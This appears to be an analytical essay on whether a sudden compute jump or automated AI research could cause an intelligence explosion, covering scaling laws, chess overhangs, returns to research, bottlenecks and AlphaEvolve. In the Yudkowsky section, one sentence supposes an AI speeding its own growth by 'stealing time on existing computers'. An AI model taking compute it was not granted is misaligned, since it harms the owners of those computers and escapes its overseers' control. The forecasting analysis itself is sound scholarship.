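Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagines that computers suddenly became a trillion times as fast in 2016, with matching gains in memory and communication between chips. He asks what developers could then have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. In his scenario, a project of that kind could use 10³⁵. He sketches five:

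| Project | Method | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a game-playing network as large as a human brain on 30,000 video games, then on text, images and video | About 10³⁴ operations for the games |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a model with 10¹⁷ weights on text, audio and video, organize copies into "bureaucracies" that divide up tasks, and breed the best ones | About 10³⁵ operations |
| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a virtual world | About 10⁴¹ operations without shortcuts |
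| Skunkworks | Test 1,000 variants of an engineering design for 1,000 generations, spending a million times as much on each simulation | A trillion times a present-day simulation |
| Neuromorph | Simulate a roughly scanned brain for a year, then vary and select, with 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations | About 10³⁵ operations |

Kokotajlo gave a 90% probability that this world would produce transformative AI by the deadline, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model, which he was discussing, implied about 50%. He estimated that raising that figure to 80% would move her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

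Some of the projects don't fit the compute budget. To fit, Crystal Nights would have to be a million times as efficient as evolution. For Amp(GPT-7), a reader noticed that Kokotajlo had counted six operations per weight for running the model instead of two, which tripled his estimate of the computation needed for the breeding. But Kokotajlo had also assumed that each call to the model produces a single token. If each call produced 1,000 tokens, the breeding would need about 500 times the whole budget.

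The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a better objection to Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each, with the same neuron model, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations and cost about $3, yet Shah knew of nobody who had produced a convincing artificial worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron because their genes, unlike human genes, can specify each neuron individually. Shah answered that even if they were 100 times as hard, the cost would be $300. He expected Neuromorph to fail because nobody knows how to connect the neurons to each other or to their inputs, and trying all the possibilities would soon use up the budget.

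This seems right about the brain simulation, which Kokotajlo thought the least promising of the five, though still more likely than not to work. The worm shows that researchers can have all the computing a project needs and still lack the knowledge to complete it. It is weaker evidence against the other projects, since engineers already knew how to train game-playing networks and language models. Kokotajlo later expressed some doubt about those too, giving a chance of perhaps 20% that language models would stop improving with scale within another millionfold increase.

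Even someone who accepts his 90% figure can doubt that a smaller jump would do much, because he designed each project to use the full trillion-fold increase.

### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws give an estimate for smaller jumps. They are equations, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, obtained

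L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6ND operations. If developers split these optimally between a larger model and more data, the rest of the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. The table shows this error for a run of 10²³ operations and for runs ten, a thousand and a trillion times larger.

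| Training compute | Removable error left | Average probability given to the correct token (geometric mean) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 100% | 13.5% | 1.1 trillion |
| 10²⁴ | 70% | 14.8% | 4 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 35% | 16.5% | 50 trillion |
| 10³⁵ | 1.4% | 18.4% | 4 million trillion |

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found faults in the original fit. With their corrected equation, a tenfold jump removes 34% of the removable error instead of 30%, and a thousandfold jump removes 71% instead of 65%.

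The equation does not show how much these small-looking gains improve what the model can do. Many tokens are either easy for any model to predict or impossible to predict, so the remaining improvement may come largely from tokens that take understanding, such as the next step in a proof. The last row is only an illustration, because it goes far beyond the runs Hoffmann and colleagues studied.

A shortage of data could become serious. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that there are roughly 300 trillion tokens of public human text. That is enough for the thousandfold jump, but the trillion-fold jump would need more than 10,000 times as much. Audio and video would help, and games and virtual worlds can generate new data, so the shortage would affect OmegaStar and Crystal Nights less than a pure language model.

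The equation does not include time, so a thousandfold increase in training compute reduces the error by the same amount whether it happens overnight or over several years. At the recent growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, compute rises that much in just under five years. On this evidence, a sudden thousandfold jump would provide roughly five years of scaling at once, and the next tenfold increase would still remove only about 30% of the remaining error.

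### What the growth of training compute achieved

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly 70 times as many as GPT-3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Training compute therefore grew by three of Kokotajlo's twelve powers of ten in five years.

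Algorithms improved too. Researchers have estimated yearly gains of 2.1-fold to 2.83-fold, which would compound to a factor of between 40 and 180 over five years. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* describes this as the increase in scale that would have given the same performance without any innovation. By that measure, the advance from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was about 100,000-fold.

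Over those years, language models went from writing plausible paragraphs to solving competition mathematics, and by 2026 they were writing proofs of new results. So much progress with five powers of ten more computing power makes Kokotajlo's confidence in twelve easier to understand. But the models have not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so we can't tell from this progress whether he is right.

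It also does not show what chips alone would have achieved. In its simulations of AI progress, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 took less compute to train than the earlier, weaker GPT-4.5. If developers had received a thousandfold jump in computing power in 2020, they could have trained a model on the scale of Grok 4, but they would not have known the methods that later taught models to reason step by step. They would still have had to discover those methods, though they could have run the experiments much faster.

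### New chess programs on old computers

We can measure an overhang directly in chess by slowing modern programs to the speed of old machines. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chips, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could examine. He first estimated that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop processor from 1994.

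In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke benchmarked the program's speed on old processors more directly and moved the date to 1997. Programs of the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006. For roughly nine years, then, people owned machines that could have matched the world champion if somebody had written the right program.

The reverse test gave an old program more computing. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version, but good desktop processors had become only eight times as fast in those years. The extra speed would have closed 30–50% of the gap in ratings, and better algorithms account for the other 50–70%.

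These tests are good evidence that overhangs exist, but they probably exaggerate how much of an overhang people could have used. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1997. Although those computers could run the program, nobody could easily have developed it without later hardware. Hippke also notes that some old machines had too little memory to run a neural-network chess program.

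A jump in speed that transforms a weak chess program may make hardly any difference to a strong one. Halving the number of positions Stockfish 8 examined per move lowered its rating by 335 points when it started from about 8,500 positions, but by only 14 when it started from 17.5 million. Other measurements at high speeds show a larger effect from changes in speed, so returns may not fall as steeply for every program.

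### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts studied 37 trends in the history of technology, looking for sudden advances. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events clearly produced, in one step, more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Another five produced between ten and a hundred years of progress. In 48 further cases, the earlier trend was too unclear to make the jump remarkable.

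The sample overstates how common jumps are, because AI Impacts began with technologies people had suggested as likely examples. For comparison, *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, and thinks even this may be too many. AI Impacts also reviewed the arguments that human-level AI is especially likely to arrive through a jump, and found them unconvincing, though not decisively so.

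Some jumps came from steady progress that passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909, but it could not fly far. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When one had the range to cross without stopping, in 1919, it went about four times as fast as the best liner. Similarly, steadily improving AI might have only a modest effect on research until it could complete a project without help.

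A sudden jump may lead to nothing further. In the mid-19th century, British warships were growing on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship of that period, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, it ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

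In the case of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, one discovery quickly led to others. In 1986 researchers found one of an unexpected kind that worked at about 30 degrees above absolute zero. The next year a related material worked at over 90 degrees, and by 1988 the record was about 125. Owning an enormous ship did not help anyone design a larger one, but the 1986 discovery showed researchers where to look for more superconductors.

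AI Impacts has also looked for overhangs in other fields because of a worry about pausing AI development. If governments banned AI progress for five years while hardware kept improving, developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* answers "No". The nearest case in the online discussion of that post is the land speed record, which partly caught up after an interruption, but the rapid progress didn't last and few people were working on it.

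One reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to rely much on evidence from the other fields. The size of the overhang would still depend on how long the pause lasted. At the recent rate, chips would become less than four times as efficient in five years, though factories could add much more computing power by continuing to produce chips.

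### When one jump would lead to more

In the simple growth equations for a speed explosion, the rate of progress depends only on the present level, so a jump has the same effect as skipping some years. With Yudkowsky's growth constant and a tenfold rise in computing power at the start, the finite-time limit for φ = 2 comes after three and a half months instead of 2.9 years. If φ is 1, the level stays ten times what it would have been. If φ is 0.5, the tenfold lead shrinks to about 1.25-fold after a century. A jump does not change φ, so it cannot turn slowing growth into runaway growth.

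Those equations treat technology as a single quantity, but hardware and software can advance separately. A sudden jump in hardware could also change who does the research. As long as people do most of it, the pace depends mainly on them. If a jump enabled AI to replace them, the number of researchers would then depend on computing power.

Whether a sudden jump would start this process depends on the programs available at the time. If no program could do AI research, a thousandfold jump would supply 95 million person-years of other work instead of 95,000. It would also allow larger models, which might be good enough to do the research. If a program could already do the research with little computing power, the process could start without a jump. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers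 could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

A sudden jump would matter most if programs that could do AI research already existed but were too expensive to run in large numbers, or if developers knew how to build them but lacked the computing power to train them. In either case, the jump would create a large research workforce almost at once. Faster hardware would also let that workforce run more experiments, which a better algorithm for reasoning might not do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of computing power the best objection to runaway progress in software alone. But the gains would continue only if the new researchers could improve AI faster than further improvements became harder to find.

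## Does research speed up as much as computing does?

Automated researchers may find that each improvement takes more work than the last, and that some steps take as long as before, however fast they think.

### Returns on intelligence

Chalmers bases his argument on an optimistic answer to the first problem, the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design will be at least 10% more intelligent than the other's best. For Chalmers's argument, the thesis only has to be true of one kind of system, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

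If anything, he expects a 10% gain to lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His evidence is that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a computer rather than nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defenders of a singularity have not supported their assumptions about growth. He objects that the Turing example is one observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These objections seem right. The thesis also leaves out time, since a designer might need a century to produce a better successor.

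In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI uses its intelligence to get faster computers or better algorithms, and these make it more intelligent, how much more can it gain the next time? He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

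When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, the reaction grows when k is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Fermi let k rise to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of the split atoms' fragments. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

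Yudkowsky's uranium example separates the size of the returns from the time they take to arrive, though he does not claim that AI must behave like uranium. An AI that designs better chips has to wait for factories to make them, but it can avoid that wait by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on existing computers.

He describes three possibilities. In the "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains ln 1,000, or about 6.908 units. If it reinvests them, the gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough for steady growth, as in the world economy, and AI gradually does a larger share of the work. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI gets large returns quickly, without having to build factories first.

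Yudkowsky thinks an explosion is more likely, partly because of human evolution. He argues that better brains did not become drastically harder to evolve, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is heavily oversimplified. The evidence also comes from natural selection, and research may run out of easy improvements at a different rate.

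### When does each doubling come sooner?

Yudkowsky's 1996 series assumed that every doubling of speed takes two subjective years of work. Suppose instead that each doubling takes m times as much work as the last. After n doublings, the next one takes 2mⁿ subjective years. But the researchers are now 2ⁿ times as fast, so in calendar years it takes

2 × mⁿ / 2ⁿ = 2 × (m/2)ⁿ

If m is below 2, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many fit into 4/(2 − m) years. If m is exactly 2, the extra speed and the extra work cancel out. If m is above 2, the work grows faster than the researchers' speed.

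| m | r | Years for the first four doublings | Years for ten doublings | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.71 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | Exponential growth |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 | Ever slower growth |

Economists usually express this with r, the returns to research, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, each doubling of speed multiplies the total work done so far by m, so

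r = ln 2 / ln m

An m below 2 is therefore equivalent to an r above 1. In the simple growth equation dX/dt = gX^φ, where φ = 2 − 1/r, it also means that φ is above 1.

Progress can therefore accelerate while ideas become harder to find, as long as the difficulty doesn't grow too quickly. Chalmers's pessimistic case, with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, is extreme by this measure. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the work needed for a given percentage gain doubles each time intelligence rises by 10% or less. It takes about seven 10% gains to double intelligence, so the work would double at least seven times, and m would be well over 100.

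### How hard did Moore's law become?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with its results in various industries, products and firms. They found research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

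According to Thorstad, this comparison covers 1971 to 2014. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 21.5 times in that period. Each doubling took about 1.14 times as much work as the last, since 1.14 to the power of 21.5 is roughly 18. This gives an r of about 5, far above the dividing line. If the designers had been programs running on the chips they designed, and nothing else had delayed them, the finite-time limit would have come after 4.7 years instead of four.

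Equitable Growth's blog post *Must-Read* objects to calling the ideas "harder" to find at all. It uses slightly different figures, with 25 doublings since the early 1970s and 25 times as many researchers for the latest one. But that doubling took density from 32 million to 64 million times its 1970 level, so it added 32 million times as much density as the first. The work per extra transistor had therefore fallen more than a millionfold, even though the work per doubling had risen 25-fold.

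The same distinction matters for a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad criticizes. In the model, the rate at which an AI improves is the design effort that goes into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In one version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times as high within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, because hardware and software had improved at a steady percentage rate. Thorstad answers that recalcitrance has been rising, because computers have become more intelligent much more slowly than hardware has improved.

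In the equations above, recalcitrance falls whenever m is below 2. Bostrom's version is equivalent to setting m to 1, which leaves out the 18-fold increase in researchers, but using 1.14 would delay the infinity only slightly. Thorstad's other point is more serious. Doubling the transistors on a chip may do much less than double the output of the researchers who run on it.

Chips may also be an unusually favourable case. Thorstad reports that spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. A given percentage gain therefore took almost twice as much research. If yields grew by 2% a year, and so by about half over those twenty years, m was about 3. Drug research became less productive too. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the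 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

Counting researchers also leaves out much of what Moore's law required. Companies spent ever more on factories, and a new one now costs billions of dollars. Faster designers would not make a factory's concrete set sooner or manufacture its machines. Better tools and faster computers each year also contributed to the chip designers' gains. An r of 5 for researchers alone is therefore too optimistic for the industry as a whole. On the other hand, the count ignores that a thousand people often duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, so the same number of hours from fewer, faster researchers might have achieved more.

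The past rate also doesn't guarantee later doublings. Ho and colleagues' middle estimate for present-day kinds of chip is a further 207-fold gain in energy efficiency, which is fewer than eight doublings.

### Returns to research on AI software

Developers can use better software without waiting for a factory to make new chips. If a developer makes its AI researchers twice as efficient, it can run twice as many on the same chips. For progress to accelerate, efficiency has to double more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles.

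Economists estimate r from the growth of efficiency and research effort, but effort is difficult to define. Suppose that efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, the lower of the two main estimates for language models, and that cumulative human effort grows by 50% a year. Then r is about 1.8. But researchers have also had much more computing power for their experiments. If people and computing count equally towards effort, and computing grows 4.1-fold a year like training compute, total effort grows about 2.5-fold a year and r is only about 0.8. With the higher efficiency estimate of 2.83-fold a year, r is about 2.6 if only people count and 1.1 if computing counts too. Whether r is above or below 1 can therefore depend on how much past progress came from having more chips.

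In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for several kinds of software, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. For image recognition, research at Epoch AI suggests about 1.4. Such estimates rest on little data, and neither a chess program nor an image recognition system is much like an AI researcher.

In a 2025 Forethought paper on automating AI research, Eth and Davidson argued that returns to software research, r, could be high enough for runaway progress, which requires r to exceed 1. Forethought's later simulations use a middle value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%.

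Even a wrong guess about whether r is above or below 1 might matter less than it seems. Suppose AI takes over all the research, and the first doubling of efficiency then takes three months. With an r of 1.2, ten doublings would take 19 months. With an r of 0.8, they would take just over six years. If efficiency grew at a steady 2.1-fold a year, they would take a little over nine years. So progress could be much faster than today's for a while, even if the doublings didn't keep getting faster. But these figures assume that researchers can keep working at full speed on a fixed supply of chips.

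### What does not speed up

If only part of a job gets faster, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out the gain from adding processors, gives

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If researchers think ten times as fast but 10% of their working time consists of steps that can't be accelerated, the whole project becomes 5.3 times as fast. If they think a thousand times as fast, it becomes 9.9 times as fast. The limit is ten, even for infinitely fast thought.

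Thorstad uses the same example, which he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. He adds that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but the next table shows that this overstates the effect. The table gives the time for ten doublings of speed, or about a thousandfold gain, if the first doubling takes human researchers two years. In the last column, a tenth of the work for each doubling still proceeds at the original human pace.

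| m | Human researchers | Automated researchers | Automated researchers, 10% of work not accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 39 years | 4.6 years | 8 years |
| 1.5 | 227 years | 7.5 years | 29 years |
| 2 | 2,046 years | 20 years | 223 years |

With the bottleneck, speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. With m at 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last until the fourth, which takes 1.4 years, and after that each takes longer. But if work becomes harder only as fast as it did under Moore's law, speed still rises a thousandfold in eight years instead of 39. That would be more than enough to change the world greatly, though it would not continue indefinitely.

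The share of slow work can also change. Yudkowsky points out that an intelligent agent will look for a way around an obstacle, unlike uranium bricks, which will not push out a rod that absorbs their neutrons. If experiments held up the researchers, they could spend more time choosing the best ones to run. Under Amdahl's law, any slow work they could not avoid would still limit the overall speedup.

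Much of the waiting in AI research is for computers, because researchers test ideas by training models, and a full training run can take months. Faster chips or more efficient training can shorten these runs. If training became ten times as efficient, a developer could train the same model in ten days instead of 100, or train for the usual 100 days and get a model equivalent to one with ten times the compute. Eth and Davidson argue that such workarounds might keep training times from stopping rapid progress. However, a developer that uses an efficiency gain to save time cannot also use all of it to make a better model.

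Chip manufacturing is a harder bottleneck to avoid. Thorstad lists the steps that new hardware requires: mining materials, building plants and equipment, and generating and distributing large amounts of energy. He thinks people may well speed these up, but not make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. This limit applies to all hardware still to be built, but not to software running on existing chips, or to the first effects of a sudden jump if the faster computers are already in place.

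Other data has to come from the world. Albert Einstein finished his general theory of relativity in 1915. He could check it at once against the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had already measured. Astronomers had to wait for a suitable eclipse, in 1919, to test whether the Sun bends starlight as he predicted. An Einstein who thought a thousand times as fast would have waited just as long for the eclipse, but he might have come up with more tests that used existing data.

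### Are the bottlenecks minor?

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel examine possible bottlenecks that Sandberg had posted to an email list, including investment, slow experiments, complex software, scarce hardware and limited bandwidth. They start from an AI that can understand its own design and compete with the best human researchers, and ask whether it could lead to intelligence 100 or 1,000 times the human level, which might bring a thousand years of new science and technology in one year.

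Money is the easiest limit on the list to overcome. In 2011 there was little investment in human-level AI, but Loosemore and Goertzel expected companies and governments to compete to fund it once it looked possible. Investors have since done so without waiting for anyone to build it first.

Their argument about experiments is more original. Research organizations complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that experiments take too long. If laboratories could use more scientists, it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the limit on how fast anyone can do experiments. Some of the extra scientists would presumably find faster methods. For instance, an AI that needed to know how a silicon crystal grows might learn this from clever small experiments instead of waiting for a large crystal.

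This is a good reason to expect the first extra researchers to speed things up, but it does not show that a thousandfold speedup is possible. In a laboratory where scientists' thinking takes up 90% of the time, people would complain about a shortage of scientists, as Loosemore and Goertzel describe. If those scientists became a thousand times as fast, experiments would take up more than 99% of the time, and the laboratory would be only about ten times as productive. To become a thousand times as productive, it would also have to do its experiments a thousand times as fast. Loosemore and Goertzel admit that some crucial experiments may resist any acceleration, and their forecast of a thousand years of science in one assumes that the speed of experiments does not become a significant factor.

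They argue that even if an AI could not improve its own program, it could still move to a computer a thousand times as fast. They consider this speedup conservative, because neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond and electronics is much faster. The argument works best for an AI that starts out running at about the speed of a brain and leaves most of its chips' speed unused. Present AI systems already run on many electronic chips in parallel, so they have nothing more to gain from replacing neurons with electronics and would need new chips, which require factories.

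Loosemore and Goertzel accept that hardware could limit the number of early AIs. If the first human-level AI needed a world-class supercomputer, people could build perhaps hundreds more with a massive effort, but probably not a million in a couple of years. They expect this to slow only the early stages, because the AIs would help make hardware cheaper. The limit is less of a problem with current language models, because the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it.

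As for bandwidth, they argue that separate AIs could work on separate problems, so few would have to wait for messages. Communication within a single AI might be more of a constraint. If every part of its working memory had to connect to every other part, doubling the number of parts would quadruple the connections. Its thinking might then become faster long before it became deeper, which would limit how much intelligence extra hardware could add.

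### Can researchers replace computing power?

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on whether more researchers can make up for it. With more researchers but no more chips, a company might plan its experiments better, find errors sooner and learn more from small models. But the new researchers might also just spend their time waiting to use the same computers.

Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If L is the amount of research labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and both matter equally at the start, a standard equation for research output is

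F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

This formula does not work directly at σ = 1, but it approaches F = √(LK) as σ approaches 1. As σ approaches 0, it approaches the smaller of L and K. The table shows what happens if the number of researchers rises a millionfold and computing power stays the same.

| σ | Research output compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | No change |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times |
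| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | About 250,000 times |

Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0.5, with shares of the original time replacing the two halves. When σ is below 1, no number of researchers can raise output above a certain limit, but there is no such limit when σ is above 1.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company's response to price changes is some evidence of σ. If computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay and the company buys much more computing per researcher, it can apparently substitute computing for researchers. If it keeps the two in about the same proportion, it probably needs both.

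Whitfill and Wu got contradictory results from two versions of the model. In one, they counted all the computing power available for research and found a σ of about 2.6, which would mean that researchers can easily replace chips. In the other, they assumed that realistic experiments needed more computing each year as the leading models grew, and found a σ of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

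The difference comes from what counts as an experiment. Suppose a company has 100 times as much computing power as before, but its largest model also takes 100 times as much to train. By the first measure, it has 100 times as much computing power for research. By the second, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. The first measure is more accurate if small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, and the second is more accurate if important effects appear only at full scale.

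The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so researchers working only with small models would have underestimated it. This gives some support to the second measure. But Gundlach and colleagues found this trend in experiments on small models, which suggests that careful researchers can learn about large models without training many of them. The truth is probably somewhere between the two measures.

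Another reason for caution about both results is that the data comes from only four companies and includes no case like an explosion in software alone. Such an explosion would give companies vastly more researchers per chip, whereas during those years they acquired more and more computing per researcher.

### Is runaway growth an extraordinary claim?

Thorstad argues that defenders of a singularity need unusually strong evidence, because they predict that growth will keep accelerating until machines far surpass people. He says it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible. He thinks bottlenecks, physical limits and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas all make it less likely. Even a small decline in research productivity, he says, would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

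A reader of an online *Summary* of the paper replied that research output can grow faster than the difficulty of the problem. If m is 1.14, so that each doubling takes 1.14 times as much work as the one before, the work for a doubling is about 14 times as great after twenty doublings, but the researchers are a million times as fast. This answers the claim that falling productivity is enough to stop an explosion, but it does not show that the researchers' output would rise a millionfold.

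The same reader doubted that runaway growth is so extraordinary, since the world economy's growth rate has risen over the very long run. If that pattern continued, a large increase in machine intelligence would be less surprising. But the pattern depended partly on a growing population, and population growth has slowed. Machines that could replace researchers might make growth accelerate again, but that is the point in dispute, and economic history cannot settle it.

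Another reader asked why the growth has to last, when a few days of it might be enough for machines to overtake people. One reply was that short-lived acceleration might resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. How long the growth has to last depends on how fast it is. A quantity that doubles every forty years grows 32-fold in two centuries, while one that doubles ten times in eight years grows about a thousandfold.

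Thorstad's strongest objection to an argument from computing speed is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each case, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972, which Thorstad thinks few people would believe.

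The result depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go players are measured by Elo rating, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises in a straight line. Chalmers grants that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there will be another on which it fails. The useful measure for runaway growth is how much faster the machines do research.

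A doubling of computing power shortens the next one if it raises the pace of research by more than a factor of m, which is 1.14 if future chips become harder to improve at the rate they did under Moore's law. Suppose returns are logarithmic, as Thorstad's examples suggest, so that each doubling of speed adds the same amount to the pace of research, taking it from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and so on. With m at 1.14, the first four doublings take 2, 1.14, 0.87 and 0.74 years. They keep getting shorter until the eighth, which takes seven and a half months, and then start to get longer. Speed never becomes infinite, but it rises a thousandfold in less than nine years, while human researchers would need 39 years.

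AI software has a much smaller margin. With Forethought's middle value for r, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.78 times as much work as the last. If returns were logarithmic there too, the second doubling would take less time than the first, but every later one would take longer than the one before it.

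## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI systems now write most of the code at one leading AI company, and they have made some of the computers and programs they run on more efficient. An intelligence explosion also requires each gain to help produce the next one, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

### AI that improves its own computers

The clearest early case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a process that imitates natural selection. A language model changes some of the better programs found so far, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for more changes. The user normally supplies the evaluator, so AlphaEvolve is useful only where a program can measure success, for example by timing a calculation.

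In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made Google's own systems more efficient, based on Google's own measurements. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made one kernel, a small program for a basic calculation on a chip, 23% faster. Google used this kernel to train its Gemini models, and the change cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini models, so an AI system had slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

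Making the kernel 23% faster cut total training time by only 1% because the kernel accounted for a small part of that time. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the total, the kernel had taken up about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5%.

AlphaEvolve's later uses still depended on people. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its use on encryption code for Google's AI chips, where a human programmer supplies the instructions, the first version of the code and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the goals and constraints that best led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

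*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses, but the best-known claim about AI and chip design is older and more disputed. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns where to place a chip's large blocks. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method. They found that simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, often did better, as did a commercial design tool.

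Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on other chips, had used far less computing power and had tested it on outdated kinds of chip. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its own AI chips, but outsiders cannot compare those layouts with what other tools would have produced. Software has laid out chips for decades, and the two sides disagree about whether machine learning beat the existing programs. The public evidence doesn't settle this.

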